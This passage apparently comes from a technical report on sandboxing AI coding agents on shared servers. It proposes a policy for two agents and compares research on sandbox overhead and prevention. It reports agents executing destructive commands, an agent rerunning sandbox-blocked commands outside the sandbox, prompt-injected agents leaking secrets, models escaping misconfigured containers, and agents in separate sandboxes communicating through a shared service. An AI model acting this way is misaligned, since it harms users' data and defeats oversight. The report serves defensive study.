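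5. Shared tools, including the document converter, are in a directory that root owns. Both agents can run them, but only an administrator can add or change one. An agent can install a package for a single job in its own workspace.
6. The whole harness runs inside a sandbox, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, neither does the agent.
7. When the sandbox blocks an action, the agent reports it and doesn't try again outside the sandbox.
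8. Only the server's administrator can change this policy. Access to B's files also requires the agreement of B's colleague. The policy file belongs to root and is outside every directory that the agents can write to.

Separate accounts are the main protection keeping A out of B's files. They also restrict A's hooks and MCP servers, even if the sandbox is misconfigured. The sandbox adds limits within A's own account and hides files that are open to everyone on the server.

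In Claude Code, an administrator can enforce part of the policy through managed settings, which take priority over the user's. Anthropic's recommended configuration turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and prevents commands from being rerun outside it. It also makes Claude Code ignore project settings that would loosen the sandbox. But the agent account's settings can still exclude commands from the sandbox or add writable directories. For this reason, the second rule keeps A from editing its permission settings, and the whole harness needs an outer sandbox.

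The administrator should also deny both accounts access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively gives access to the host, which would undo the separation between A and B. If either agent needs containers, giving that agent its own virtual machine is safer.

Alongside the policy, administrators need a record of what the agents tried to do. OpenAI says it runs Codex internally with centrally managed settings, network rules and logs of the agent's actions. Codex can export approval decisions and tool results, but this is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it before the first incident. The logs should go to an account that neither agent can write to.

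These rules will slow some tasks. A has to wait for an administrator if it needs a new shared tool, and someone has to decide in advance how to handle any command that can't run in the sandbox. But A's original request needs no exception. A can read `report.docx` in its workspace, run the shared converter with the paper size it wants, and leave the PDF in its outgoing folder.

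## Tests of what sandboxes prevent and what they cost

The policy for agents A and B would slow some of their work, and an administrator can't learn how much from product documentation. Several research groups have measured the overhead sandboxes add and, less often, what they prevent. Most of these groups tested a sandbox they had built themselves.

### How YoloFS holds back an agent's changes

The most detailed tests are of YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after collecting their 290 reports. In 41 of those reports, a sandbox had blocked legitimate work, such as a build or a test suite, or had left exposed files that needed protection. They concluded that nobody can list in advance which files an agent will need. YoloFS therefore lets most changes go ahead, but only in a private copy:

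1. The agent's command sees YoloFS as the root of the directory tree, so all its file operations go through YoloFS.
2. When the command writes to a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. It records deletions and renames without touching the originals.
3. The agent's later commands see the changed files, while the originals stay as they were.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.
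5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

This doesn't help with reads, because reading a password can't be undone. For reads, YoloFS uses rules on paths. A rule can allow all access, allow only reads, ask the user before writing, ask before any access, or deny everything. If a command reaches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. The user can answer once or turn the answer into a lasting rule, which takes effect immediately. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission. Landlock can't do the same, because a running process can never loosen its own restrictions.

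If A changed the paper size in B's configuration file under YoloFS, B would still load the old file the next morning. But A's user would decide whether to commit the change, possibly without knowing whose file it is, and B's colleague would have no say.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also destroys something. One code formatter, for instance, deletes documentation. In some projects the agent could predict the damage by reading a short script, while in others the destructive code was behind a chain of scripts or inside a compiled program.

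The tests compared Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Sonnet 4.6 in both cases. They also included early-2026 versions of Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, all without YoloFS.

| Agent | Damage went through | Asked the user first | Other outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | None |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | None |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 2 commands never ran |
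| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | Agent undid 8; 3 awaited the user's review |

In one of the eight cases, Claude saw that a packaging command had deleted the source code, the README and the licence. It immediately restored the previous snapshot before reading the scripts to find out why.

In the other three cases, Claude noticed the changes but accepted them. A deployment script had deleted the source code after copying it, an installer had overwritten settings with production defaults, and a repair tool had reset two configuration files. In each case, the damage looked like something the task might require. How readable the command was doesn't explain the misses, since one was a single readable script and another a compiled program. Two of the three cases involved configuration files. That is a bad sign for shared machines, where a changed setting may look just as reasonable to an agent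 that doesn't know who depends on it.

*Benchmark methodology and results*, on the YoloFS website, gives YoloFS 11 out of 11 and every other set-up zero. That is too generous to YoloFS, because in three cases the agent didn't object to the damage and there was no human reviewer who might have. Codex also left the decision to the user, yet it scores zero. Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue that the two differ because Codex showed only the command, while YoloFS shows which files changed. But they didn't test whether people make better decisions when they can see the changed files. The fairest comparison is between Claude Code with YoloFS, which undid the damage in eight cases, and Claude Code alone, which questioned the command in one.

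The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing README was easy to spot. A real build can change thousands of files. YoloFS gave Claude both a list of changes and a way to reverse them, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

### Undoing a change and preventing it

A directory restriction can block a change only if a rule already covers the file. Undoing a change works even for mistakes nobody foresaw, but only if the system recorded the change and nothing outside its control has acted on it.

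Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Staging could in principle reverse the overwriting and deletion, but only refusing the read or blocking the data from being sent out could have stopped the leaks. Of the cases where the reports showed whether users could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, so a reliable undo would be very useful.

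Many undo features are incomplete. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that Claude Code's snapshots cover individual files but can't capture changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`. Snapshots like these would have missed the 107 skills that an installer added in Cincinnati. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring files may not be enough, because it doesn't restore the processes that were using them. If A changes a setting, restarts a server and then restores an earlier snapshot, the file has its old contents but the server still runs with the new setting.

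The simplest way to make changes reversible is to copy the whole project first. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) did this with a 250-megabyte project and recovered from all 20 induced failures, but a package installation took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. The paper reports this as 14.5% overhead, but its times give about 39%.

YoloFS copies only the files that change. In tests on a one-gigabyte file, its read and write speeds were within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's. In a longer test that repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

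### Routine work with fewer interruptions

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. They gave the agents 112 tasks, each with a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching. The files were inside the project, outside it, or reachable through a symbolic link, a file that points to another path. A program simulated the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" wherever it could.

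| Agent | Success on all tasks | Success outside the project | Requests to the user per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 100% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 97% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 97% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 55% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user for approval less than half as often, and its success rate was essentially the same. It needed no approval inside the project, because the user could still discard any change made there. Outside the project, it needed about one approval per task.

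Codex asked for permission just as rarely with an ordinary sandbox. It made more tool calls because when a command failed in the sandbox, it asked the user and ran the command again outside. Its 100% success rate includes this work done without the sandbox and depends on the user approving every request. Like Anthropic's 84% reduction in permission prompts, these results measure how often agents interrupt users and don't measure safety.

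### What Sandlock adds to each command

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock, their sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, on a Linux workstation in May 2026. They first ran ten checks of whether it allowed and blocked what its policy specified, and all ten passed. A command could read and write only in permitted places and connect only to a listed host, and the limits on memory and the number of processes held. The checks show that Sandlock blocks a plain attempt at a forbidden action, but they did not include an AI agent or any attempt to break out of the sandbox.

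Sandlock slowed programs only slightly. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, a user could notice Docker's delay but not Sandlock's. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox. It reached only about 76% of its normal speed in Docker.

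Passing network messages through Sandlock's supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. A request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so nobody would notice the added delay.

However, Wang and Zheng measured the start-up and Redis figures with only Sandlock's default fixed rules. They give no timings for capturing a command's file changes for later review. The supervisor captures these changes by default, but Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a separate filesystem also by Wang and Zheng. Zhong and colleagues, who developed the competing YoloFS, compared the two filesystems and found that BranchFS wrote about 85% more slowly than the ordinary filesystem. Their result is still a good reason to measure the capture feature before relying on it.

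Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner pytest all worked unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic compatibility study for later. The kernel may be a bigger obstacle on servers, because Sandlock won't start on versions older than Linux 6.12, and Ubuntu 24.04's default kernel is 6.8.

### SideKernel on macOS

SideKernel, which Prasakis developed and described in October 2026, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. It automatically shares the current folder with the microVM. A small program on the Mac adds the login credentials to Claude's requests, so the credentials don't have to stay inside the microVM.

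Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products in 23 tests. Each test checked whether a product had a built-in way to do something useful, such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12.

These scores measure convenience. Prasakis based the tests on problems reported in his own survey, then scored his own product, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. He didn't measure speed or try any attacks, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The argument that it is secure relies on the microVM's design, which doesn't protect files in the shared folder.

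One test that SideKernel failed does matter for security. SideKernel can block all internet traffic except to Claude's provider, but it can't allow just one more site. To let an agent download a single package, users therefore have to give it access to the whole internet.

### Do most users run agents without a sandbox?

Prasakis writes in his introduction that, "anecdotally", most users of coding agents don't run a sandbox, and cites his survey for support. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never used one, so 42 (62%) were working without one.

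Prasakis found the participants through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security. He expects people elsewhere to use sandboxes less. That is plausible, but the survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Asked why they had never used one, 7 of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all 7 had it switched on, the share without a sandbox falls to 35 of 68, or 51%. Another 26 of the 68 used Codex, which sandboxes commands by default, so some may have had a sandbox without counting it. The survey is decent evidence that many technically skilled people don't set up a separate sandbox, but it doesn't establish that most users have no sandbox at all.

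Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Among the 33 current and former users, 4 complained that it was slow. If these answers are at all typical, turning sandboxes on by default would protect more people than speeding up the sandboxes.

### Do tighter limits make agents less useful?

In the 112 routine tasks, confining an agent to its project did not hinder work inside it. Every set-up completed all the tasks inside the project except Gemini CLI, which completed 92%. Outside the project, Gemini CLI's success fell to 55%, mostly because its own policy blocked access. Zhong and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the user had asked for the access, but the same refusal would be a success if A were trying to read B's credentials.

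Tests of single operations can't show how limits affect longer jobs. *Permission Denied* (2026) provides better evidence by testing 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under increasingly strict policies like those companies use. The restrictions included read-only filesystems, limited network access and no administrator rights. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%.

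The researchers also checked which tasks were still solvable under that policy, to separate the agents' failures from tasks the policy had made impossible. Blocked agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, even though they could have stopped early. Some of the performance loss therefore comes from how agents respond to being blocked. The model whose success rate fell least also lost the most efficiency, perhaps because it tried more alternatives.

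A limit interferes much more with an agent's work when it blocks something the task needs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studied coding agents whose work included uploading reports, and attacked them with injected instructions to send secrets too. A restrictive sandbox that blocked the network prevented all observed harm from the attacks, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set of runs and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agents, the uploads worked again, but some secrets also leaked.

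Some of this loss may be avoidable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a model to ask for less access, and the model's success on ordinary tasks also rose. This result comes from training rather than a sandbox, but it suggests that agents can learn to work within limits.

Strong isolation doesn't have to slow file access much either. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put an agent and its supervising program in separate virtual machines, which the hardware protects even from the host. Filesystem performance fell by less than 15%. Network bandwidth fell by half or more, though they say this has little effect on typical agent tasks.

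So the objection is right about limits that don't fit the task, but mostly wrong about restricting an agent's writes to its workspace. That policy would add little work for A as long as the shared converter is available. Without the converter, A might spend an hour looking for another way to make a PDF.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What it protected | Against what | Tests | Cost in time or failed work |
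|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, hidden damage | Original files, until the user commits | Routine commands that destroy files | 11 tasks | The user's review, not timed |
| Zhong and colleagues, routine work | Files outside the project | No harmful behaviour tested | 112 tasks | 0.4 requests per task; no loss of success |
| Wang and Zheng | Files, network and memory | Plain attempts at forbidden actions | 10 checks, without an agent | About 5 milliseconds per command |
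| Prasakis | Mac files outside the shared folder | No harmful behaviour tested | 23 convenience tests | Not measured |
| *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* | One project | Destructive commands and failed changes | 10 scenarios | 1.8 seconds on one installation |
| *Permission Denied* | What company security policies cover | No harmful behaviour reported | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 12 agents | Up to 18.3 points of success; up to 167.3% higher cost |
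| Singh and Srinivasa | Secrets | Injected instructions to disclose them | 8 and 24 harmless tasks, plus attacks | 2 and 12 harmless tasks failed |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Files, network and credentials | An agent that controls its whole virtual machine | Speed tests on one development board | Under 15% of filesystem performance; at least half of network bandwidth |

The overheads in the table aren't directly comparable, since the researchers used different machines, tasks and models. The evidence on speed is stronger than the evidence on prevention, because a benchmark can run a command thousands of times, while researchers have to think of each kind of harm before they can test for it.

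### Shared services and a second agent

A sandbox can also fail because of how it is set up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found with its benchmark SandboxEscapeBench that models could escape misconfigured containers. OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed that agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through a shared package service. Services that several agents can write to therefore belong inside the boundary, under the same restrictions as shared files.

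None of the tests of YoloFS, Sandlock or SideKernel put two agents with separate tasks on one machine. The closest was a Sandlock check in which one command could read a private directory and another, running under different rules, could not. A and B need the same separation, but the check involved no agents and no missing tool.

Zhong and colleagues say that YoloFS gives agents working at the same time separate views of a shared workspace. They didn't test this, and they leave conflicts between sessions to other systems. Suppose two users' agents edit the same project file in their private copies, and both users approve the changes. YoloFS commits a change by replacing the old file with the new version, so the second commit could erase the first agent's work.
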